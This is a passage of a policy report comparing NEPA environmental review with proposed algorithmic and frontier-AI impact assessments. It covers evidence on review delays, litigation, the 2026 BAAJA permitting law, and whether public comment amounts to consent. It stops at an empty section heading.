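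A 2002 law already required federal agencies to write privacy impact assessments for some of their computer systems, but nobody outside the agency had a right to demand that an inept assessment be corrected. Froomkin wanted to add the threat of a lawsuit, which he thought had made agencies take NEPA seriously. Under his proposal, a plaintiff who showed that a notice was incomplete could delay the project until its sponsor fixed the notice.

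Froomkin also copied NEPA's levels of review. Newsgathering, small-scale recording and data collection with meaningful consent would fall under categorical exclusions. A larger project could avoid a full notice if its sponsor reduced the harm enough, and everything else would need one. His example was the clothing retailer Nordstrom, which had tracked shoppers through their phones and put up small signs telling them to switch the phones off if they objected. Nordstrom could have avoided a full notice by combining the data and deleting the originals, but would have had to publish one if it wanted to keep or sell the raw data. Nordstrom dropped the tracking within days of the public learning about it, which supports his view that disclosure alone can change behavior.

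Froomkin changed the NEPA model in two ways. He complained that an approved EIS is "basically good forever" and that agencies rarely check whether promised mitigation happened or worked. His notices would expire after perhaps five years, and sponsors would have to report on the results in the meantime. He admitted that industry or Congress might find it too harsh to switch off a running system when its notice expired. As an alternative, he suggested letting the operator continue but pay a penalty based on the number of people it was watching.

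Froomkin's largest departure from NEPA was to cover private projects with no federal involvement. That would need a new law, and it would raise a constitutional objection, since making someone wait before gathering information can restrict free speech. His proposal did not limit what a sponsor could collect after disclosing it. He defended this as a starting point, because privacy has no standard unit of measurement and nobody knew in 2015 how much data companies and agencies were gathering. He hoped that better information would lead to stronger rules later, as it had for pollution.

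### Alternatives to predictive policing

In the 2010s, many American police departments bought software to predict where crimes would happen or who would be involved. The two rigorous studies available, from Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, found no benefit over ordinary policing. The software could also send more officers to Black neighborhoods simply because police had made more arrests there before. Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed requiring police departments to publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting such a tool.

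Selbst concentrated on alternatives, which the old government-wide regulations called the heart of an EIS. Those regulations contained six rules about them, and he thought five would transfer directly:

- Explore all reasonable alternatives.
- Describe each in enough detail for readers to compare them.
- Include the option of doing nothing.
- Identify the preferred option in the draft.
- Include ways to reduce the harm.

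He mostly dropped the remaining rule, which required agencies to consider alternatives outside their own legal authority. Police have few such limits on their authority, although he could imagine a department needing better data that belonged to another agency.

A department would have to explain its design choices, measure how well each version worked, and compare the effects on different racial groups. It would not have to explain why the software produced those effects, since even the designers might not know. This part of the proposal suits modern AI, because developers can often measure what a model does but can't explain why it does it.

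Software has almost unlimited alternatives, because a designer can always change the data or what the program tries to predict. Selbst relied on the word "reasonable" to keep the list of alternatives manageable, and on the threat of lawsuits to keep it from becoming too short. He insisted that the department finish the statement before spending money on the project, because officials who had already committed the money would be reluctant to conclude that they should buy nothing.

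Under this proposal, the public would comment twice on a police department's impact statement, once on its scope and once on a draft. Residents might point out, for example, that several definitions of a fair prediction conflict, and ask the department to justify its choice. The police department would have to do more to involve the public than the Energy Department now does, since the Energy Department no longer has to publish a draft EIS.

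Selbst also wanted stronger judicial review than NEPA provides. Judges could examine the police department's final choice as well as its paperwork, and the law could tell them to give discrimination extra weight. But he recognized that people disagree about what counts as discrimination, so a judge with too much power would be settling a political question that Selbst would rather leave to the police and the public.

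### The AI Now framework

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group, extended the idea from the police to every public agency. Its framework covers software that helps decide, for example, which school a child attends or how a teacher is rated. Before acquiring a system, an agency would publish the system's purpose and reach, assess its likely harms, and explain how outside researchers could study it once it was running. The public could then comment. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with a shorter update if little had changed.

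The framework applies however an agency gets the software, because a review tied to purchasing can easily miss software that wasn't bought. The data company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. NEPA has a similar weakness because its reviews depend on a federal decision.

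Reisman and colleagues had trouble defining which systems agencies should review. They did not want an agency to have to assess an official's spell-checker, but a narrow definition could miss the systems that matter most. They proposed that each agency write and publish its own definition, which residents could challenge. They also wanted agencies to make vendors waive trade-secret claims over test results and other information needed for accountability.

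The framework gives the public stronger recourse than NEPA does. If an agency's assessment was inadequate, the public could go to an oversight body or a court, and the process should allow them to stop a system that fails to benefit the people it affects. But the framework's list of key elements does not include a comparison of alternatives, and the framework covers private companies only if they sell to the government.

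### The Algorithmic Accountability bills

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke tried to fill that gap with the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which they introduced in 2019 and revised and reintroduced in 2022 and 2023. Congress has not passed any version. The bills would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to require large companies to assess software they use for important decisions about consumers, such as hiring or lending.

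The 2022 version would make a company describe the process its software would replace and the known faults of that process. This description resembles NEPA's no-action alternative, and it is useful because a biased program may still be better than the biased people it replaces. The company would consult affected groups where possible and send the FTC a summary, only part of which would be public. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law, but a rejected job applicant could not sue over a poor assessment.

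| NEPA feature | Froomkin | Selbst, for police | Reisman and colleagues | The 2022 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early disclosure | To the public, before the project starts | To the public, before adoption | To the public, before acquisition | Mostly to the FTC |
| Alternatives | Encouraged by the threat of bad publicity | Full comparison, including no action | Not a key element | Comparison with the existing process |
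| Public comment | Feedback while plans are being designed | Two rounds | At least one round | Consultation, with no general comment period |
| Review by courts | Private suits over disclosure | Review of the procedure and the choice | Challenge before a court or oversight body | Suits by government only |
| Private companies | Yes, for large projects | No | No | Yes, if large |

The proposals that give the public the most power apply to government. When a proposal covers private companies, as the bills do, the assessment is mainly between the company and its regulator. Frontier developers are private companies, so they would most likely face this kind of assessment.

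### How companies turn assessment into compliance

*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Moss, Metcalf and colleagues, 2021) reported that the idea was gaining momentum in company boardrooms as well as in government. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst returned to his earlier proposal and asked what companies would do with it. He argued that only the people who build a system have the information and expertise to assess it, so a regulator must leave them some discretion and depend on their cooperation.

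However, companies have their own reasons for assessing a product. A lawyer may discourage engineers from writing down a risk that could later appear in a lawsuit, and a manager may not want a review to delay a launch. Selbst discusses this as "legal managerialism", in which companies translate a legal duty into internal procedures that serve their own goals. A rule meant to make engineers consider harm early can become a form that the compliance department completes after the engineers have made the important decisions.

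Selbst still supported the idea. He distinguished the aim of making companies reduce harm early from the aim of producing records that regulators can learn from. He expected the first to be difficult, but even imperfect records can help with the second. He recommended that regulators study how companies develop software and find the "pause points" at which engineers could naturally stop and report what they know. A requirement that fits the way engineers work is harder to reduce to filling in a form.

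NEPA has a similar problem. A company that wants a permit may write the EIS itself, and the department that leased land at Portsmouth cleared its own lease by ticking three boxes. But an agency can visit a site, test the water and hire its own biologist. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model unless the company provides access, so an AI company has much more control over the information than a permit applicant does.

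### Who defines an impact

An assessment measures a proxy for harm, called an impact, which somebody has to choose. A company that sells hiring software might compare the rates at which the software rejects men and women. That comparison would miss the harm to an applicant who gives up looking for work after a series of unexplained rejections. Metcalf and colleagues (2021) warned that the chosen measures can diverge from the harms people suffer. They described what makes an assessment adequate, and when it happens, as "contested outcomes shaped by fraught power relationships".

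*Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a report from the research institute Data & Society, turned this criticism into a way to judge any assessment scheme. It breaks a scheme into ten components, including who does the assessment, what triggers it, whether the public can see it and contribute to it, and what happens to people who suffer harm. Another is the forum, an outside body to which the assessor must answer. Without a forum, a company can publish an honest assessment of a harmful product and keep selling it.

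The Boulder City case shows why it matters which body examines a review. The land bureau's reuse of its solar farm review stood until an appeals board with the power to stop the project examined it. Under NEPA, though, Congress and the courts had spent decades defining what counts as an environmental effect. A law on AI would have to specify who defines AI's impacts, or the company will define them.

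### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has the longest experience with a mandatory scheme. Since April 2020, most federal departments that automate a decision about a member of the public, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa, have had to complete an online Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. Officials answer about a hundred questions on the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a score, which puts the system at one of four levels, ranging from effects that should be brief and reversible to effects that are permanent. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including outside review, and a human must make the final decision at the top two levels.

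This is quicker and more predictable than NEPA, which leaves an agency to judge whether effects are significant. The score also determines what the department must do, whereas an EIS only informs a decision. But the officials who answer the questions are the same ones who want the system, and good answers about mitigation can lower the score. The public sees the result but has no formal chance to comment on a draft.

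In April 2024, the Canadian government had published only 18 assessments, while a register compiled by Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed 303 automated tools, nearly all of them federal. A person who relied on the official assessments would have known about only a small part of the government's automation. The gap does not prove that departments broke the rules, because many of the tools were older than the requirement or made no decisions about individuals.

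### US federal agencies

On 3 April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US agencies to write impact assessments for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the assessment and other minimum safeguards in place, including testing, human oversight and a way to appeal. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its likely effects and its costs. Somebody who did not build the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk.

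An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. NEPA imposes no such substantive duty. However, OMB gave the public a much smaller role than NEPA does. Agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses and summaries of waivers, but OMB did not tell them to publish the assessments. A resident can therefore learn that an agency uses a system to screen benefit claims without seeing the analysis that justified it. Agencies should seek public feedback where they judge it appropriate.

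### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then notify a national regulator. The article does not require a comparison of alternatives or a public comment period.

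Compliance cannot be judged yet because the duty has not taken effect. It was due to start in August 2026, but that July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027.

### Why a frontier training run is different

Most proposals that borrow from NEPA date from 2015 to 2021 and concern software designed for a particular task. Little work from 2025 or 2026 applies environmental review to frontier models.

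A police department that buys prediction software knows how it will use the software and who lives in the city. It can test two programs on the same past crimes and compare where each would send officers. A company about to start a frontier training run has no finished model to test. It can make forecasts from smaller or earlier models, but it may discover important abilities only during training or after release, and its customers will find uses that the company never considered.

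Several parts of the earlier proposals are hard to apply to a general model. The EU's assessment starts with the groups that a system will affect, which for a general model could be almost everyone. A pathogen designed with a model's help would also harm people who had never used the model. Reisman and colleagues suggest definitions that begin with a decision, such as rating a teacher, but a training run involves no decision about an individual. The company could compare alternatives, such as training a smaller model, leaving out dangerous data or not training a model at all. But to measure their results, as Selbst wanted the police to do, it would first have to train every version.

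Reviewing each use of a general model separately would miss risks that fall outside those uses. If a hundred agencies adopted the same model and each carefully assessed its own use, such as answering tax questions or summarizing medical records, none would have a reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a sewage system. The Atomic Energy Commission's plan to study breeder reactors one plant at a time had the same flaw.

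## How much delay does NEPA cause, and what does it buy?

Requiring reviews of frontier training runs would slow developers down, and half a century of experience with NEPA provides evidence of how long such reviews can take. Critics of the act often say that an environmental review takes four or five years, which is close to the average for an environmental impact statement (EIS). Defenders answer that nearly all reviews are short, which is roughly true of the full set of reviews that agencies do.

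### How long reviews take

The Government Accountability Office's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) cites estimates from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) that about 95 percent of NEPA reviews are categorical exclusions, less than 5 percent are environmental assessments (EAs) and less than 1 percent are environmental impact statements (EISs). These shares are rough because most agencies do not count their exclusions. CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) still puts exclusions and EAs together at about 99 percent.

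Nobody has government-wide figures on how long the shorter reviews take. CEQ cites an average of 9.6 months for EAs at the Department of Transportation, but that covers only EAs that the department began and finished between 2021 and 2023. This excludes any that took more than three years, so the true average is probably higher.

EISs are easier to time because agencies must publish them. CEQ's *EIS Timelines* page describes its first large data set, which covers 1,276 EISs from 2010 to 2018 and measures the time from the notice of intent to the record of decision. The January 2025 update added reviews through 2024, for a total of 1,903, or about 127 a year. It measures the time to the final EIS, as the 2023 deadlines do, but also gives the time to the record of decision.

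| Period | Notice to final EIS, median | Notice to decision, median | Notice to decision, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

The mean is at least a year above the median in both periods because a few reviews take much longer than the rest. If five reviews take one, two, two, three and fourteen years, the median is two years but the mean is 4.4. In CEQ's data, agencies finished 542 EISs within two years, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. CEQ prefers the median as a guide to the typical EIS. A developer also has reason to care about the mean, since it cannot know in advance whether its review will be slow.

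News reports often leave out these distinctions. AM 590 The Answer's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* says that environmental reviews often run to nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years. Those figures are close to the averages for EISs in the 2010s, but they are too high for a typical recent EIS and far too high for the 99 percent of reviews that are not EISs.

Agencies were also completing EISs faster before the latest reforms. The median time to a final EIS fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, and the share finished within two years rose from 24 to 41 percent. CEQ published these results a week before President Biden left office and credited his administration's reforms, among others. But the cause is uncertain because, as CEQ acknowledged, agencies had begun many of those EISs before the reforms, and the two-year deadline had been in force for less than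 two years.

### What the clock leaves out

Review times are counted from the date an agency publishes a notice of intent, but the developer may already have spent a year or more surveying wildlife, drilling test wells and negotiating over its application. The 2023 deadlines give agencies a reason to move more work into this earlier period, since an official with two years to finish an EIS can wait to publish the notice until much of the research is done. Some of the recent improvement in review times could therefore come from agencies starting the count later.

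CEQ's figure also stops at the final EIS, which precedes the decision by a median of 2.8 months and a mean of 5.3. After the decision, the developer may still need other permits or have to defend a lawsuit. The data exclude supplemental EISs, which agencies finished for 106 actions between 2019 and 2024. They also exclude EISs that agencies are known to have canceled, so the average omits projects whose developers gave up, even six years into a review.

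But the measured review time can also overstate the delay. It includes pauses when a developer runs out of money, redesigns the project or waits for Congress to fund it, because agencies have not consistently recorded them. And a developer can arrange loans, finish engineering plans and apply for state permits while the agency works. If those tasks would have taken two years anyway, a two-year EIS adds little or nothing to the schedule. To measure the delay NEPA causes, a researcher would have to know when each project would have started without it, and no data set contains that.

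### Pages and money

The page limits that Congress set for an EIS in 2023 are almost the same as those CEQ recommended in its 1978 regulations. Agencies routinely exceeded the recommended limits. According to R Street (2021), a free-market think tank, the median EIS length peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019, below the historical median of 397.

GAO found that most agencies do not track what they spend on reviews. The Energy Department, an exception, paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million and a mean of $6.6 million per EIS from 2003 to 2012. The most expensive EIS cost $85 million.

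Those sums are small compared with the price of a large project, for which most of the cost of review comes from waiting. A company that has already spent $1 billion of borrowed money at 8 percent interest pays about $80 million for a year's delay. Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), an article in a trade magazine, reports two national estimates from industry groups, $7.9 billion a year in costs to American manufacturers and $1.5 trillion in delayed infrastructure investment. Both cover federal permitting as a whole, so NEPA's share is unknown. Many of the delayed projects will still go ahead, so the $1.5 trillion is not all lost investment.

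### How often opponents sue

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), by the legal researchers John Ruple and Kayla Race, examined 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that only about one in 450 NEPA decisions is litigated.

Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University got a very different result in *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2023). They followed 355 projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28 percent of the projects before construction, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and half of the pipelines. Most of these suits included a NEPA claim.

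The two rates are compatible because Ruple and Race divided the number of lawsuits by all NEPA decisions, including exclusions for routine work that few people would challenge. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 decisions, 9,500 are exclusions, 400 are EAs and 100 are EISs. If opponents sue over 28 of the EISs and nothing else, the litigation rate is 28 percent for EISs but 0.28 percent overall, or about one in 360. The higher rate is more relevant to a large AI campus that needs an EIS, although Bennon and Wilson did not study data centers.

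The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that wants faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022 (Nikki Chiappa, Ted Nordhaus and colleagues, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, 2024). On average, 4.2 years passed between the agency's decision and the end of the appeal. Agencies won about 80 percent of the cases. Advocacy groups brought 72 percent of all the cases, and ten organizations brought about a third.

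The 4.2-year figure covers only disputes that reached an appeals court, and many lawsuits end sooner. Construction can also continue during a suit unless a court stops it or lenders become unwilling to fund it. Chiappa and colleagues take the agencies' high success rate as a sign that most of these suits delay projects without improving them, but agencies may win so often because the threat of a suit makes them prepare their reviews carefully.

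The threat of a lawsuit can also delay projects that nobody ever challenges. Officials risk losing a lawsuit if they leave out a topic but risk very little by adding 40 unnecessary pages, so lawyers and consultants tend to advise more study. Counts of lawsuits don't include this delay, and a low rate of suits could even be a result of the extra study.

The evidence for this effect is suggestive. R Street reports that agencies spending longer on their NEPA documents won more often in court, and that the Forest Service, which worked quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to be sued. But the Forest Service approves logging on land where people hike and hunt, so it might attract lawsuits however long its reviews took. The years since *Seven County* offer a better test. If agencies wrote long documents mainly because they feared losing in court, the documents should get shorter now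 that judges defer to agencies. The page limits would also shorten them, though, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

### The case that NEPA costs too much

The law professor Nicholas Bagley makes the broadest argument in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), which is that American lawyers treat procedure as a source of legitimacy and rarely consider its drawbacks. He argues that every added step gives well-organized opponents another way to block the government, whether it is trying to build or regulate a pipeline. He thinks an agency earns public trust mostly by doing its job well, which it cannot do if it spends years defending its paperwork.

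Brian Potter, who writes about construction, points out in *How NEPA Works* (2022) that most laws specify what a builder may do, whereas NEPA requires an agency to study a project's effects and leaves a court to decide later whether it studied them enough. The developer cannot be sure what will satisfy the court, and this uncertainty can deter investment even when the review itself would have been quick.

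In *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), the economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that, after inflation, the government spent more than three times as much per mile on interstate highways in the 1980s as in the 1960s. Labor and material prices did not explain the increase. The timing fits the rise of what they call "citizen voice", the new power of residents to use laws including NEPA to demand changes such as noise walls and detours around neighborhoods. This is some of the most careful work on the subject, but it cannot separate NEPA's effect from that of other changes in the 1970s, such as richer homeowners and a stronger environmental movement. Some of the money also bought things that residents wanted. Liscow proposes giving the public more influence early in planning and opponents less power to sue afterwards.

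In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought this criticism to a wide audience on the political left. They argue that laws written to stop a reckless government from bulldozing neighborhoods now obstruct the housing, trains and clean power that liberals want. Solar projects support their point, with the highest rate of lawsuits in Bennon and Wilson's sample. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *NEPA Timelines for Clean Energy Projects* reports that, among the energy projects it studied, solar and wind had the longest EISs and hydroelectric and nuclear the shortest.

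### Staff, budgets and other laws

David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, disputes how much NEPA obstructs clean energy. In *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (2024), he found that fewer than 5 percent of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed an EIS, because most are on private land. The high rate of lawsuits over solar farms thus applies to a small group of projects, many of them on federal desert land. He thinks local opposition and a shortage of transmission lines are bigger obstacles for the rest.

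In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (2022), Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny used more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020 to study the causes of delay. They found that choosing a less rigorous level of review often did not lead to a faster decision, and that delays frequently came from staff turnover, unstable budgets, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the requirements of other laws. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes weakening environmental law, likewise concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life.

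These replies are convincing about staff, since an agency with one hydrologist and ten applications will be slow under any statute. They are less convincing about other laws, because agencies often do the work those laws require as part of the NEPA review. If a protected bat delays an EIS by a year, the Endangered Species Act would probably have caused that delay without NEPA. But if the agency spends the year protecting its chapter on bats against a lawsuit, NEPA is partly to blame. The Forest Service data can't settle this for AI campuses either, since thinning a forest raises few of the issues raised by a gas plant that supplies a data center.

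### Does review change decisions?

Serge Taylor's classic study *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined how the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service responded to NEPA in the 1970s. Both agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists to write their environmental impact statements. These specialists argued inside the agencies for less harmful designs, and they had influence because their colleagues knew that other agencies, environmental groups and judges might read the statements.

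Environmental staff usually won changes that cost little and left their agency's main goal intact, such as moving a road away from a stream. They were much less successful when a change threatened the project itself. Taylor explains how a law that could not forbid anything could still affect what agencies built, but his evidence is interviews and documents from two agencies, with no comparison group. The environmental movement might have pushed the same agencies to hire biologists even without the law.

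Ruple and Mark Capone attempted a more quantitative test in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate* (2016). They compared what oil and gas companies first proposed in the Mountain West with what the government approved after an EIS, and found that the approved versions generally did less environmental damage. Willow, where the government approved fewer drilling pads than the oil company wanted, fits this pattern. This is evidence that projects change during review, but it does not show that NEPA caused every change. Other laws also required protection for air and wildlife, and a company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it needs.

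Around 1990 the Energy Department was under pressure to choose a new reactor for making tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. It was still working on the environmental impact statement when the Cold War ended and the need for tritium fell. Energy Secretary James Watkins postponed the choice and told Congress in 1992, "thank God for NEPA", because the technology others were pressing on him would have been wrong for the country. The department later decided to use an existing power reactor. The review helped partly because it took so long, which makes this an awkward example for NEPA's defenders.

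In 1998, people commenting on a draft environmental impact statement for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico warned about wildfires. The Department of Energy added a wildfire to the accidents it studied, and the laboratory began clearing trees around vulnerable buildings. In May 2000, a large fire burned across part of the site without destroying its main nuclear facilities. The benefit came from the draft, which the department no longer has to publish.

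NEPA's supporters often cite both cases, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such things happen. In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane and colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 EISs against what happened. Few were clearly wrong, but many were too vague to be proved wrong. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without a NEPA review on a large scale, so the evidence supports only the modest claim that review often makes a project's design less harmful and occasionally prevents a serious mistake, but seldom stops a project that the agency wants.

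### The SPEED Act and the law that overtook it

The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The bill would have narrowed NEPA's scope and tightened its deadlines. Oil & Gas Journal's *US House passes permitting-reform bill; Senate still must act* (2025) explains that it would have confined a review to the project's own effects, excluding upstream and downstream ones. It would also have given opponents 150 days to sue, restricted who could sue and limited what a court could order.

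The SPEED Act went to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee with a late amendment that would have let the government keep delaying or canceling offshore wind farms (ENR, *House Passes NEPA Review Overhaul*, 2025). Senators wrote their own package, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which its sponsors said contained provisions from the House bills (National Law Review, *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text*, 2026). President Trump signed BAAJA on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The SPEED Act will lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, but much of what it proposed is now law.

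BAAJA replaces many of the rules that courts applied in NEPA cases over the past fifty years. The law firms Greenberg Traurig (*Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026) and Foley & Lardner (*Congress Passes BAAJA*, 2026) summarize the main changes, as does the National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*.

| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Generally six years | 150 days |
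| First court | Usually a trial court | A federal appeals court |
| Who can sue | Anyone with standing, normally after raising the issue with the agency | Only people who raised the issue in a detailed comment and allege direct harm |
| If the agency loses | The court could cancel the approval or halt work | The agency corrects the review within 180 days while the approval stays in force |
| Late reviews | The agency could extend its deadline after consulting the applicant | An extension needs the project sponsor's approval |

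The rule about comments applies only to comment periods after the law took effect. BAAJA does not require agencies to publish a draft EIS for comment, so a resident may have to raise an issue before seeing any analysis.

The most important change is to remedies. Under BAAJA, the Corps could have kept building the Elk Creek Dam while it corrected its EIS. A court can still halt a project that probably violates another federal law, as the Tellico Dam did.

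The law also makes approvals hard to withdraw. Agencies may not revoke or reopen a permit that was in effect on or after 6 November 2026, except for reasons such as a violation or an urgent danger to life or the environment. If a court finds that an agency revoked or reopened a permit in bad faith, the developer can recover up to half of its construction costs. These limits matter for any project whose dangers become clear only after it starts.

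Other provisions reduce how much agencies review. Agencies can rely on a programmatic review for ten years instead of five, and on reviews by states and Tribes. The Corps can issue nationwide wetlands permits, like the one at Buck Canyon, for ten years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so the Energy Department's July 2026 procedures will probably not last long.

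CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that the bill's supporters included labor unions, fossil fuel groups and the clean energy industry. Energy Secretary Wright said permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars' worth of projects. Many environmental groups and Tribes opposed the bill, as did most Democrats in Congress.

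In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter asking the House to reject the bill, law professors Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) argued that EISs were already getting faster and that further cuts would save little time. They also objected that developers could sue to force quick approvals, while residents could not get a court to pause a project over a faulty review. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, analyzed an earlier text. He considers the 150 days plenty of time for anyone who took part in the review, but argues that the limits on courts would leave NEPA unenforceable. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that it would be unenforceable against agencies that act in bad faith.

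A court can still order an agency to correct its review and supervise the work, so "unenforceable" is slightly too strong. But the developer may have finished the building by then, and a corrected review would come too late to change its location. Taylor's research suggests that specialists inside agencies had influence because their colleagues feared what a judge might do, so agencies may listen to them less now that a judge can do so little. How much time BAAJA will save is also uncertain. It should reduce delays for the minority of projects that opponents take to court, and it may let officials write less defensively, but it will do less about staff shortages. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), just before the House vote, that Congress also had to give agencies enough money to do permitting well.

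### The paid fast track

Congress had already let developers pay for faster NEPA reviews. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) proposed an optional fee in June 2025, and Congress enacted a version of it that July in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. A developer applies to CEQ and pays 125 percent of the expected cost of the review, or of supervising it if the developer writes the document itself. An EA is then due within 180 days of payment, and an EIS within one year of the notice of intent. The median EIS in 2024 took more than twice that long.

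Based on the Energy Department's old median cost for an EIS, the fee would be $1.75 million. That is trivial for a company building a $10 billion data center but could be too much for a small solar firm. Early drafts of the bill would have protected paid reviews from lawsuits, but Congress removed that protection. After a developer pays, the agency can still refuse the project or choose another alternative.

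Whether an agency can meet the shorter deadline depends on its staff. Hiring more specialists could speed up everyone's review. But if the same hydrologist still has the same ten applications to review, the developer who paid moves to the front and the other nine wait longer.

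## Does a public comment period amount to consent?

Faster reviews address developers' main complaint about NEPA. Residents complain instead that an agency can invite their comments, read them all and still approve a project that nearly every commenter opposed.

A patient consents to surgery when a doctor has explained the risks and the patient could have said no. But officials can inform people who live near a proposed data center, listen to them or even bargain with them without giving them any power to refuse it.

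### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the federal government on involving residents in its urban programs, separated these forms of involvement in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the bottom two of her ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or treat their anger as the problem. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Residents learn about a plan, give their opinions or sit on an advisory committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain real power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership, officials must negotiate with them. Delegated power can include a veto, and under citizen control residents run the program themselves.

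NEPA did not exist when she wrote, but most of its steps are easy to place.

| Step | What residents get | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion posted online | Notice of a finding the agency has already made | Informing |
| Notice of intent and scoping | A chance to suggest alternatives and effects to study | Consultation |
| Draft EIS, if the agency publishes one | A chance to criticize the analysis | Consultation |
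| County or Tribe joins as a cooperating agency | A hand in the study through their government, but no veto | Placation |
| Final EIS and record of decision | The agency's reasons | Informing |
| Lawsuit | At best, usually a corrected study | None, though a settlement can create a partnership |

No step in NEPA review reaches "delegated power" on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. But the ladder measures only how much power residents have, and a higher rung is not always fairer. Arnstein listed objections to citizen control, the top rung, including higher costs and the splitting of public services into small units. A federal agency answers to an elected president and Congress, so moving its power to a town does not necessarily make a decision more democratic.

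### The case against comment periods

Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, attacked NEPA in *The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA* (1973), when the law was three years old. He wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that making officials explain themselves in detail improved their decisions. He called faith in procedural reform "nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". He expected that hired experts would support their employers, and that agencies would stand by their traditional friends, whatever a statute made them write. Sax wanted citizens to be able to challenge the decision itself. He had drafted a 1970 Michigan law that let anyone sue over pollution and let a judge rule on the harm.

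The timing of comment periods supports his suspicion. CEQ's own 1997 study of the act's first 25 years found that agencies often started the process too late for it to be fully effective, and that citizens sometimes felt treated as adversaries. A private applicant has normally chosen its site and much of its design before the agency asks for comments. When an agency skips the draft EIS, the public comments early enough to matter but has no analysis to read.

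Organized groups also take part far more than individuals do. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). Before publishing its proposals, EPA had about 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. Industry then filed about 81 percent of the comments, and public interest groups filed 4 percent.

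At local meetings the imbalance can favor a project's opponents instead. *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), by Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer, examines who spoke about new housing at planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. About 63 percent of the speakers opposed the housing and about 15 percent supported it. They were older than other voters and much more likely to own their homes.

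However well argued an objection is, the agency only has to consider it, and can respond by explaining why it changed nothing. Critics therefore think NEPA fails both developers, who wait for years, and residents, who spend those years objecting and still cannot refuse the project.

### Do comments change decisions?

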